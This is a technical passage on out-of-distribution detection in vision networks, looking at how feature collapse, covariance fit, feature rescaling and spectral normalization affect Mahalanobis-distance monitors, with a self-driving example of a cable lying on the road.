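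The detection results suggest that it separates them fairly well. When the unfamiliar images came from other domains, such as house numbers or chest X-rays, the average AUROC was 0.912 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.874 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.817 for the energy score, which depends only on the class scores. Scores that gave more weight to low-variance directions did better.

### What the audit of eight datasets found

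To measure the severity of collapse, Yang and colleagues used the trace ratio $t$ defined earlier and the effective rank

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, the effective rank is $k$. Exact neural collapse gives $C-1$, so a ratio of effective rank to classes near 1 indicates severe collapse.

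| Dataset | Training images | Trace ratio | Effective rank per class | Mahalanobis AUROC, other domains | Mahalanobis AUROC, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 0.009 | 0.86 | 0.963 | 0.893 |
| Food | 50,250 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Fashion items | 31,500 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 0.985 | 0.756 |
| Satellite images | 14,625 | 0.065 | 1.15 | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 0.072 | 1.06 | 0.992 | 0.580 |
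| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 0.651 | 1.13 | 0.859 | 0.704 |
| Waste | 2,310 | 0.772 | 13.2 | 0.947 | 0.787 |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 0.895 | 61.6 | 0.846 | 0.628 |

Yang and colleagues classify the first six datasets as severely collapsed. The yoga network fits that description poorly, since two thirds of its variance lies within classes. Its effective rank is low because that variance is confined to a few directions, which are not necessarily the ones that separate the classes.

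They explain the mild collapse on waste and rocks by the visual variety within those classes, but it may also be due to fewer weight updates. The three datasets with the highest trace ratios are also the three smallest. Because every network trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256, the rock network received roughly 1,500 updates and the kidney network about 127,000.

The most collapsed networks did better on average than the others, which suggests that collapse isn't catastrophic for detection. The five with a trace ratio below 0.1 had an average AUROC of 0.951 on other domains and 0.756 on held-out classes, against 0.884 and 0.706 for the remaining three. These averages don't show that collapse helped, because the rock network has 2,048 features and only 1,245 training images, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix, and poor estimates may account for the lower figures. Yang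 and colleagues also report that fine-tuning DINOv2 on single-domain data lowered its effective rank over time while false alarms generally increased. That comparison avoids differences between datasets, but fine-tuning also changes many other things about a network.

The kidney network detected inputs from other domains almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, but detected held-out kidney classes hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.580. The network and its trace ratio were the same in both tests, so a single measure of collapse can't predict how well a monitor will detect a particular anomaly.

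Held-out classes resemble in-class anomalies more closely than images from other domains do, because they share the training images' instrument, style and texture. They were hard to detect on most of the datasets. To catch 95% of them, the Mahalanobis monitor had to flag 70.1% of ordinary images on average.

Collapse is unlikely to be the only reason. Yang and colleagues also applied the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv2, which had not been trained on these datasets' labels, so the labels could not have collapsed its features. It detected other domains with an average AUROC of 0.996 but held-out classes with only 0.623, compared with 0.724 for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. To detect a held-out class, the features have to represent how it differs from similar classes. General visual knowledge didn't provide that here, and training on related classes provided it only in part. Yang and colleagues therefore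 propose Teacher-Guided Training, which keeps the classification loss while preserving information from a general-purpose network.

### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

Other experiments found detailed structure inside classes that looked fully collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until the usual measures indicated neural collapse. The features formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes.

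To test how much information remained, they first reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together. They then used k-means clustering to divide each merged class into two groups. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the original features, with the resulting ten groups as labels. On new images, this classifier identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

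The subclusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. This is strong evidence that a small within-class spread can be highly organized and that a low trace ratio does not imply identical features. A Mahalanobis distance can still respond to this structure.

The result did not hold for every network or every pair of subclasses. DenseNet behaved like ResNet, but in VGG the original classes within a pair were indistinguishable by distance even early in training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. Its features mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept buses and trains separate from bicycles. When they assigned the classes to 20 groups at random, the subclasses separated much better.

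Similarity probably matters because it determines whether one set of patterns is enough to recognize the whole class. A network can recognize both bicycles and motorcycles by their wheels and handlebars, so it doesn't have to learn to tell them apart. No pattern covers both airplanes and dogs, so a network that must give them the same label still has to learn to recognize each.

Two theoretical results fit this explanation. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu prove that a small network keeps subclasses apart when the data come from four clusters with perpendicular means, two clusters per label, so that subclasses with the same label have nothing in common. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyzes data in which all members of a class share a pattern and each subclass adds its own. If a class has $k$ subclasses, each subclass pattern is about $k$ times rarer than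 the shared one. The neurons that detect the subclass pattern grow about $k$ times more slowly and end up about $k$ times weaker, so the network can barely detect the subclass.

The cable frame belongs to the second kind of data. It contains the same road, lane markings and sky as any other "clear road" frame, and these are enough to determine the label. The bicycles and motorcycles are therefore a more realistic case for a monitor than the merged CIFAR-10 classes, which are a favourable one.

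### Why a rare hazard is harder to find

Recovering a subclass is also a different task from raising an alarm about it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training frames labelled "clear road" contain a cable. In one direction of feature space, these frames are centred at a distance $\Delta$ from the others, and both groups have standard deviation $s$. The cable group then lies $(1-q)\Delta$ from the class mean, and the variance of the whole class in that direction is $s^2+q(1-q)\Delta^2$. If the monitor fits a Gaussian to this class alone, the centre of the cable group has a squared distance of

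$$\frac{(1-q)^2\Delta^2}{s^2+q(1-q)\Delta^2}.$$

For groups ten standard deviations apart, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean to the center of the cable frames is 0.96 when half the frames contain a cable, 49 when one in a hundred does, and 100 when none do. With two equally common subclasses, as in the merged CIFAR-10 classes, the monitor would score both as normal because the Gaussian widens to include them, even though the features separate the two almost without error.

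By this calculation rarity should help the monitor, but the calculation assumes that the network has already moved the cable frames away from the others, which is less likely when they are rare. In the model with a common pattern, a subclass's neurons grow in proportion to how often its pattern appears. If the same proportion held for a hazard in one frame out of a thousand, the network would learn the cable's pattern about a thousand times more slowly than the road's. If a hazard is absent from the training data, training does not push the network to learn its pattern, and any separation has to come from patterns the network learned for other purposes. This was the case for the dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues. In the experiment with merged labels, however, thousands of CIFAR-10's dogs appeared in training under the same label as airplanes.

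When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu recovered the ten classes, they also had an advantage that a safety monitor lacks, because they knew that each merged class had exactly two parts of equal size. K-means clustering is designed to minimise the total squared distance to the group centres. Cutting a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $s$ in half reduces that total by about $0.64s^2$ per example, while isolating a fraction $q$ of examples at distance $\Delta$ from the rest reduces it by $q(1-q)\Delta^2$. If one frame in a thousand contains a cable, isolating those frames is better only when they lie more than roughly 25 standard deviations from the others. At smaller distances, k-means applied directly to the features would split the ordinary frames into two arbitrary halves. Their method also used t-SNE, which changes the distances, so the figure of 25 isn't exact for it, but the bias toward large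 groups remains.

Finally, a person has to interpret the clusters. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu matched their recovered groups to the original classes by trying the possible assignments and reporting the most accurate one, which requires the true labels. If a monitor's builders found a small, distinct group of "clear road" frames, they would have to look at the images to learn whether they contained cables or wet asphalt. If the hazard first appears after deployment, there is no group to examine, and the monitor has to assess a single frame.

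## Which properties of the safe data predict whether the monitor will work?

A car manufacturer with no photograph of a cable on the road can still examine the features of thousands of ordinary frames before it sells the car. It can check whether the fitted Gaussians describe those features well, and correcting a poor fit often improves detection. Across vision networks, the product of two simple measurements of ordinary data also correlates with how many unfamiliar images the monitor accepts. However, no measurement of ordinary frames can determine where an unknown hazard will lie in feature space.

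### The same monitor on 22 networks

In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) investigated why the same Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. They collected publicly available vision transformers, some trained on labelled photographs, some trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and some trained to match images to captions. Most had then been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

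Janiak and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and measured the monitor's FPR@95 for each network on five sets of unfamiliar images. Two are close to ImageNet: SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose creators removed anything belonging to an ImageNet class. The other three are further away: iNaturalist's plants and animals, OpenImage-O's varied photographs, and close-up textures.

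In the 2026 revision of the study, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over the five sets, ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% across the 22 networks. Classification accuracy predicted this share poorly. A version of EVA02, a transformer trained by filling in missing parts of images, had 82.0% accuracy and accepted 53.4% of unfamiliar images, while another transformer with 78.5% accuracy accepted only 35.7%.

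### Local dimension and spectral slope

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how many directions the data occupy around a typical point. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have a local dimension of about two, even though the sheet takes up three-dimensional space. If $r_j(h)$ is the distance from a feature $h$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour among ordinary features, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

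$$\mathrm{LID}_k(h)=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(h)}{r_k(h)}\Big]^{-1}.$$

This works because, if the neighbours evenly fill an $m$-dimensional ball, a fraction $\rho^m$ of them lie within a fraction $\rho$ of its radius. The average of $\log(r_k/r_j)$ is then about $1/m$, so inverting it gives $m$. Let $m_k$ be the average estimate over all images.

The spectral slope measures how quickly the within-class variance falls from one direction to the next. The engineer sorts the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma_W$ from largest to smallest and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

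$$\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i.$$

The slope $s$ is negative. At $s=-0.01$, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so with 768 features the largest variance is over 2,000 times the smallest.

Janiak and colleagues multiply the two measurements to get $P=m_k|s|$. If the logarithms lie exactly on the line, the variance falls by a factor of $e^{-P}$ over $m_k$ consecutive directions. If $P$ is 0.1, for example, the variance falls by about 10% over as many directions as the data locally occupy.

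When the product was lower, the monitor accepted fewer unfamiliar images. The rank correlation between the product and FPR@95 was 0.85 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.72 for the relative distance. Single measurements correlated only moderately with the plain distance's performance. One reason may be that networks can reach the same product in different ways. A network with a local dimension of 10 and a slope of $-0.01$ has the same product as one with a local dimension of 20 and a slope of $-0.005$. These networks would look very different to an engineer who measured only dimension or only slope.

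Janiak and colleagues explain the product as a trade-off. In their account, when the local dimension is low, unfamiliar images have few directions in which to stand out, so the classes need a steep spectrum that confines them tightly. When the local dimension is high, looser classes are acceptable. This explains how the two properties could offset each other, but not why a lower product should be better. At a fixed local dimension, a lower product means a shallower spectrum, which they treat as a sign of looser classes.

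The correlation of 0.85 probably also overstates how well the product would predict a new network's performance. Janiak and colleagues compared 37 single measurements before trying combinations. They had only about 20 networks, including six versions of EVA02, so the best combination will look good partly by chance.

### Size and stretch

The 2026 revision offers a more precise account of why both measurements might matter. Let $\delta=h-\mu_c$ be a feature's deviation from its class mean, and let $p_i$ be the share of its squared length along the direction $v_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then exactly

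$$D_c(h)=\underbrace{\|\delta\|^2}_{\text{size}}\times\underbrace{\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{stretch}},\qquad p_i=\frac{(v_i^\top\delta)^2}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

Size is the feature's straight-line distance from the mean. Stretch is how heavily the monitor weights the directions in which the feature deviates.

In the two-feature road example, the ordinary frame at $(0.5,0.2)$ has size 0.29 and stretch 4.31, which multiply to 1.25. The frame with the cable, at $(0.5,1)$, has size 1.25 and stretch 20.2, which multiply to 25.25. The cable increases size and stretch by similar factors, 4.3 and 4.7, but straight-line distance reflects only the increase in size.

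Janiak and colleagues measure how unstable the scores of ordinary images are by the variance of $\log D_c$, which splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log\text{size})+\mathrm{Var}(\log\text{stretch})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\text{size},\log\text{stretch}).$$

The covariance was mostly negative, presumably because feature vectors with unusually large deviations tend to deviate in high-variance directions, which count for less. Under the Gaussian model with $p$ features, the total variance of $\log D_c$ should be about $2/p$, so with 768 features the scores of class members should typically vary by only about 5%. Much larger variation on held-out data means the Gaussians fit poorly.

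The split also suggests why a shallow spectrum could help. With 768 features and a slope of $-0.01$, the scores of two ordinary images that deviate equally far can differ by a factor of up to about 2,000, depending on the direction of each deviation. With a slope of $-0.005$, the factor is at most about 46. When ordinary scores vary less, the threshold can be tighter. But unequal weights also make the cable in the road example detectable, so a flatter spectrum can't be better for every hazard.

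To test the split, Janiak and colleagues rotated the deviations at random, which changed the variation in stretch but left size unchanged. They also replaced each image's shares $p_i$ with the average shares, which removed the variation in stretch. Both results follow from the formula, so they confirm the algebra but can't show that unstable ordinary scores cause poor detection.

The link to local dimension and slope is weaker. Janiak and colleagues approximated each network's instability, under various rescalings of its features, by a weighted sum of $\log m_k$, $|s|$ and a measure of how far the spectrum deviates from a straight line. Even with weights chosen separately for each network, the median rank correlation between the approximation and the true instability was only about 0.54, and the correlation varied widely between networks.

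### Rescaling features to unit length

Feature lengths are easier to check and to correct. For a Gaussian class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of a feature has mean and variance

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\big(2\lambda_i^2+4\lambda_i\mu_i^2\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the component of $\mu$ along $v_i$. Suppose each of 1,024 features has variance 1 and $\|\mu\|^2=1{,}024$. The squared length then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length itself varies by only about 2%. The lengths in SwinV2-B vary far more than that. Mahalanobis++, the remedy that Müller and Hein propose, rescales every feature to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians, and needs no retraining and no unfamiliar images.

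Across 44 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, rescaling lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped in 41 of them. For SwinV2-B, FPR@95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. For one ResNet-50, it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which alone accounts for more than one of the 7.6 points of average improvement. Rescaling also fixed the problem with very simple pictures. The number of artificial categories, such as noise and plain colours, in which the SwinV2 monitor accepted more than 10% of the images fell from 10 out of 17 to zero.

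Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts, and rescaling raised their FPR@95 from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Janiak and colleagues found increases of about three percentage points for what appear to be the same two networks. Checking feature lengths would have shown that these networks had little to gain from rescaling. Some smaller transformers trained with the same recipe did benefit, so an engineer who knows the recipe would still need to measure the lengths.

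Rescaling also made the covariances of different classes more similar. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein's measure of how far class variances depart from the shared estimate fell from 0.26 to 0.12. A finding by Linderman and colleagues may help explain this. In a vision transformer's features, a class with above-average variance in one direction tended to have above-average variance in nearly all directions. Differences in feature length would produce this pattern, because multiplying a class's features by $t$ multiplies its variance in every direction by $t^2$.

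A poor shared covariance concentrates false alarms in some classes. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the SwinV2-B monitor's false alarms came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and rescaling raised this to 728. With 50 test images per class, false alarms spread at random would come from about 920 classes. So even after rescaling, the monitor was too strict for some classes and probably too lenient for others.

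Rescaling features prevents the monitor from using their length. If a hazard doubles a feature's length without changing its direction, the rescaled feature is the same as it would be without the hazard. This can hurt detection, since Haas and colleagues found length useful for detection in networks trained with normalized features.

### Choosing the amount of rescaling

Janiak and colleagues turn the choice between original and unit-length features into a continuous one, which they call radial scaling:

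$$\phi_\beta(h)=\frac{h}{\|h\|^{\beta}}.$$

The new length is $\|h\|^{1-\beta}$, so if one feature is twice as long as another, the ratio of their new lengths is $2^{1-\beta}$. This ratio is 4 when $\beta=-1$, 2 (unchanged) when $\beta=0$, 1.41 when $\beta=0.5$, and 1 when $\beta=1$. When $\beta>1$, the longer feature becomes the shorter one.

The best $\beta$ varied considerably between networks and between unfamiliar datasets. In the 2025 version of the study, Janiak and colleagues used a regression to predict it from the geometry of the safe features. They fitted the regression on the other unfamiliar datasets, so the method still needed some unfamiliar images. For the plain distance, the regression explained only a quarter of the variation in the best $\beta$. Part of the rest cannot be predicted from the safe features even in principle, because two unfamiliar datasets can have different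 best values for the same network and safe data.

The 2026 revision replaces the regression with a rule that uses only safe data. The engineer computes $P(\beta)=m_k(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$ on a grid of $\beta$ values and averages $P$ at the two ends of the grid. The engineer then picks the $\beta$ between the ends where $P$ is furthest above or below that average.

Across networks, a lower product went with better detection. But within a single network, the curve usually rises to a peak, and this rule then selects the highest product. An engineer therefore cannot simply minimize the product.

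The choice can also depend on where the grid ends. Suppose the products along the grid are 0.10, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.10. The first and last average 0.10, so the rule picks the second value. If the engineer adds a fifth value with a product of 0.14, the average rises to 0.12 and the rule picks the third value.

The improvements are small, as Janiak and colleagues report for a main set of 12 networks. The larger set of 21 includes more exceptions.

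| Average FPR@95 over five datasets | Original features | Unit length | Scaling chosen from safe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative distance, 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Plain distance, 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative distance, 21 networks | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

For the plain distance on 12 networks, the chosen scaling reduced the number of accepted images from 372 to 353 per thousand, which is only 7 fewer than with unit length. The improvement over unit length was 1.2 percentage points on the two datasets closest to ImageNet and 0.4 points on the others. With the chosen scaling, the monitor still accepted 57.8% of the images in the two closest datasets.

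In the larger set, the chosen scaling beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 networks, matched the better one on four, and did worse than the better one on seven. On a large version of EVA02, it did worse than both, with an FPR@95 of 40.2% compared with 37.0% for the original features.

Results for the same method again differ between papers by more than these gains. For what appears to be the same vision transformer with its original features, Müller and Hein report 84.5% accuracy and an FPR@95 of 25.7%, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and 35.7%. An engineer should therefore compare the settings on their own system rather than rely on published averages.

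### When some classes are rare

The road data in a real car would contain far more clear roads than blocked ones. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, studied networks trained on such long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and the others have few. In representative networks, the feature vectors of rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes. A distance computed from the original features therefore partly depends on how common a class was in training.

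They also measured the variation that the class scores, or logits, cannot register. Let $P_{\text{null}}$ project onto the directions that the last layer's weights map to zero, and let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of class $c$. The measure is

$$A_c=\mathrm{tr}(P_{\text{null}}\,\Sigma_c\,P_{\text{null}}).$$

Rare classes often had more of this hidden variation than common ones.

Their longer features may explain part of the difference. Variance grows with the square of length, so features 1.13 to 1.49 times as long would have 1.3 to 2.2 times the variance even if nothing else differed. A large $A_c$ doesn't mean the hidden directions would reveal a hazard, since the variation may be harmless.

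Peng and colleagues then compared four Mahalanobis variants, with original or unit-length features and with separate or shared covariances. Their simplest network used the ordinary classification loss with an adjustment for class frequency. Its average AUROCs were:

| Features | Covariance | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | separate for each class | 0.465 | 0.504 |
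| Original | shared | 0.454 | 0.548 |
| Unit length | separate for each class | 0.777 | 0.720 |
| Unit length | shared | 0.857 | 0.784 |

On the original features, the distance did little better than chance with either covariance. Rescaling the features brought most of the improvement, and sharing the covariance added another 0.06 to 0.08. On the same network, the energy score reached 0.851 on CIFAR-10 and 0.734 on CIFAR-100. With both changes, the distance barely beat it on CIFAR-10 but had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100.

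The combination of unit length and shared covariance was the best of six scores for 8 of 11 networks on long-tailed CIFAR-100, but for only 5 of 11 on long-tailed CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network, it did slightly worse than the original distance (0.706 against 0.720). On a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, it raised the simplest network's AUROC from 0.529 to only 0.635.

Low effective rank in the covariance matrices was a warning sign. Across four CIFAR-100 networks, the median effective rank was about 3.3 for separate covariances of the original features and about 115.5 for the shared covariance of unit-length features. When variance is concentrated in about three directions, the inverse covariance is unreliable in the others. However, effective rank has several definitions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. If one direction has variance 10 and 99 others have variance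 1, the entropy formula used to audit single-domain networks gives about 88. Dividing the total variance by the largest, as Janiak and colleagues do, gives about 11.

### Using known classes as practice anomalies

Another way to use safe data is to treat part of it as unfamiliar. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and adjust the monitor's settings until it separates the removed classes from the others. They average the results over many random choices of classes and apply the settings to the original network.

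Tests of the method covered five feature-based detectors, but not the Mahalanobis distance. Detector rankings could change depending on which unfamiliar dataset researchers used for tuning, so a realistic substitute for that data would be valuable. Tuning on removed classes helped most with detectors that have many settings. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 images, a detector with seven settings had an AUROC of 0.654 when tuned on random noise and 0.787 when tuned on removed classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting barely changed (0.762 with noise and 0.767 with removed classes).

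On ImageNet, tuning the seven-setting detector on removed classes gave a higher AUROC than tuning it on real unfamiliar photographs when the test images were similar to ImageNet (0.781 against 0.768), but a lower one when they were very different (0.919 against 0.953). The main drawback is having to train extra networks, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet.

A removed class is still an imperfect stand-in for the cable, because it was distinct enough to get its own label, whereas a frame with a cable looks like "clear road" in almost every respect. A closer test would leave a known subtype out of an accepted class, for example by removing all frames with wet asphalt from "clear road", retraining, and checking whether the monitor flags those frames.

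### What an engineer can measure

The most important factor is how close unsafe inputs land to the class means, which can't be determined from the safe data. In the comparison of 22 networks, the monitor on DINOv2 accepted 1.4% of iNaturalist images but 77.3% of SSB-Hard images. The safe data were the same in both tests, as they were for the kidney-tissue network. A manufacturer faces the same problem if the features of one kind of hazard lie far from every class mean and those of another lie at the "clear road" mean.

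The evidence for the product of local dimension and slope is also limited. It comes entirely from vision networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, and a system with two classes or text inputs may behave differently. The following measurements are still worth making, preferably on held-out safe data.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lengths in each class, compared with the Gaussian prediction | whether rescaling is likely to help | whether a hazard differs mainly in length |
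| Differences between class covariances, compared with simulated sampling error | whether one shared covariance fits all classes | which class a hazard will resemble |
| Number of examples and effective rank of the covariance | whether the inverse covariance is reliable | whether a hazard lies in the poorly estimated directions |
| Local dimension times spectral slope | roughly how a vision network compares with similar ones | the detection rate for any particular hazard |
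| False alarms in each class | where the threshold is too strict | how many hazards the monitor misses |
| Detection of known classes or subtypes left out of training | whether the monitor notices that kind of novelty | whether it notices other kinds |

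## Can a monitor recover what the last layer suppresses?

Engineers can try to recover a suppressed anomaly in four ways. They can change training so that the penultimate features keep more of the input, read an earlier layer of the same network, transfer information from a second network, or reweight the features they already have. Which method would reveal the frame with the power cable depends on where the network loses the frame's deviation from "clear road". Reweighting is enough if the penultimate layer still contains the deviation. Reading an earlier layer helps if only the last few layers remove it. If no layer represents the cable, the engineer needs different training or a different network.

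### Preserving distances during training

The two-sided bound given earlier for feature collapse is the bi-Lipschitz condition. Its lower bound, $L_1\,d(x_1,x_2)\le\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|$, would prevent the network from giving the cable frame and a frame of empty road the same feature. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to encourage it. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the network's sensitivity at an input departs from a fixed value. It is easy to program but slow, and how well it works depends on the exact weight of the term. A reversible network uses only layers that can run backwards, so it loses no information, but it needs considerably more memory and can be hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the third method, which combines residual connections with spectral normalization and takes less computation.

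A residual block adds a correction $g(u)$ to its input $u$ and outputs $u+g(u)$. Suppose $g$ never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $\alpha$. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-\alpha)\|u-v\|\le\|(u+g(u))-(v+g(v))\|\le(1+\alpha)\|u-v\|.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the block can't merge two different inputs. With $\alpha=0.5$, twelve such blocks in a row can shrink the distance between them by at most a factor of about 4,100 and stretch it by at most a factor of about 130.

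Spectral normalization is a way to limit $\alpha$. A linear layer with weight matrix $A$ stretches distances by at most $\sigma(A)$, the largest singular value of $A$. During training, the method repeatedly estimates $\sigma(A)$ and multiplies $A$ by $c/\sigma(A)$ whenever the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$. This controls the upper bound directly, but the lower bound comes from the residual connection. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), which normalizes two layers added to the end of a vision transformer, therefore claims only an upper bound for those layers.

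In practice, the lower bound is rarely guaranteed even in residual networks. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* chose the limit $c=3$ by cross-validation. This lets layers triple distances, so $\alpha$ can exceed 1, in which case $1-\alpha$ is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a network, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, so they extended spectral normalization to those layers. No training method can make the lower bound hold for all inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a continuous function can't map all possible lists of 3,072 numbers to 640 features without merging some of them. The bound can hold at best on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs.

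Another problem is that the distance $d$ should measure differences in meaning, but spectral normalization works with straight-line distance between pixel values, which Postels and colleagues argue isn't meaningful for images. Suppose the cable changes 300 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a cloud's shadow changes 100,000 pixels by 0.1 each. The distance from the original frame is about 8.7 for the cable frame and 31.6 for the shadow frame. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would keep the cable visible in its features, but the harmless shadow would change those features much more. A Mahalanobis distance could correct for this if the training frames contained enough shadows, because it divides by the variance along the directions in which shadows move the features.

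### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and its critics

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues combined these features with Gaussian discriminant analysis. They trained a residual network with spectral normalization and made two small changes to its architecture. When an ordinary ResNet shrinks the image, its shortcut path typically keeps one of every four positions, so they averaged all four instead. They also used an activation function that passes a small part of each negative value. Both changes make the network respond to more of its input, and the averaging could matter for objects as thin as a cable.

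After training, one Gaussian is fitted to each class in a single pass through the training data. If a new input has low density, the monitor treats it as unfamiliar and disregards the network's prediction. If the density is high, the entropy of the class probabilities indicates whether the input is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Using both measures helps because an ambiguous input can have high density, and an unfamiliar one can get a confident prediction.

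The table gives the average AUROC over 25 training runs on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network.

| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, entropy of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary training, Gaussian density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Spectral normalization, Gaussian density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

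The full method performed about as well as an ensemble of five networks with roughly a fifth of the computation, and accuracy stayed at 96.0%. The main drawback is that the engineer has to retrain the network.

The table also shows that spectral normalization contributed rather little. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, most of the gain came from using a Gaussian density instead of entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter more than the normalization. VGG-16, which has none, reached only 0.893 on house numbers with a Gaussian density, and 0.896 with spectral normalization added. But VGG-16 was also less accurate (93.6%), so the missing connections may not explain the whole difference. Normalization did help in one harder test, raising the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831 for networks trained on CIFAR-100, but their AUROC on house numbers stayed at 0.875.

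The method also did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected to fool ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.594, compared with 0.507 for entropy.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) isolated the effect of conditioning in a small network trained on five of CIFAR-10's classes. Adding spectral normalization and a residual connection improved detection of house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628 for a score based on disagreement among an ensemble of last layers. For a score computed from the features without labels, detection of the five remaining classes rose from 0.456 to 0.505, which is still about chance, so smoother features don't help every detector.

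Postels and colleagues raised a different objection. As images gradually changed, the density was worse than an ordinary network's entropy at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong prediction looks more unusual than a random correct one. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, the density had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy and 0.850 for an ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the density had an AUROC of 0.635 and the entropy 0.762.

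The largest failure was in simulated driving. Postels and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene at midday, then tested them with a lower sun and rain. The density's AUROC for detecting mislabeled pixels was 0.467, compared with 0.854 for entropy. Pixels with unusual features were therefore slightly less likely to be mislabeled than pixels with ordinary ones.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which answer a different question. Mukhoti and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they tested whether the monitor could tell them from clean ones, and density did better than the other single-pass methods. A street in the rain has unusual features whether or not the network labels it correctly. When the label is correct, a monitor that flags the street does well on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs but badly in the test by Postels and colleagues,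 and in a real car it would raise a false alarm. Postels and colleagues also tested density alone, whereas the original method then uses entropy to judge inputs with high density. The combination might do better, though entropy wouldn't help with a cable frame that the network confidently labels "clear road".

They also found that, in tests on rotated digits, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to the quality of the uncertainty estimates for *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features. This finding is more damaging to the theory that the monitor works by preserving distances, because stronger normalization should then improve its estimates.

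### Reading an earlier layer

An engineer who can't retrain the network can monitor an earlier layer instead. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers can lose information about the cable but can't add any. An earlier layer therefore contains at least as much of this information as the penultimate layer does. Collapse also tends to be strongest in the penultimate layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found this in ResNet-18 networks, even when it measured collapse on corrupted images.

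Going back too far has its own drawback, since early layers respond to every shadow and texture. Jimenez and Katzfuss look for a compromise, which they call a probabilistic skip connection:

1. Compute the trace ratio $t$ at every layer and keep the layers where it is above 0.2.
2. At each of these layers, assign validation images to the nearest class mean, and choose the layer with the highest accuracy. If its ratio is very close to 0.2, use the layers just before and just after collapse together.
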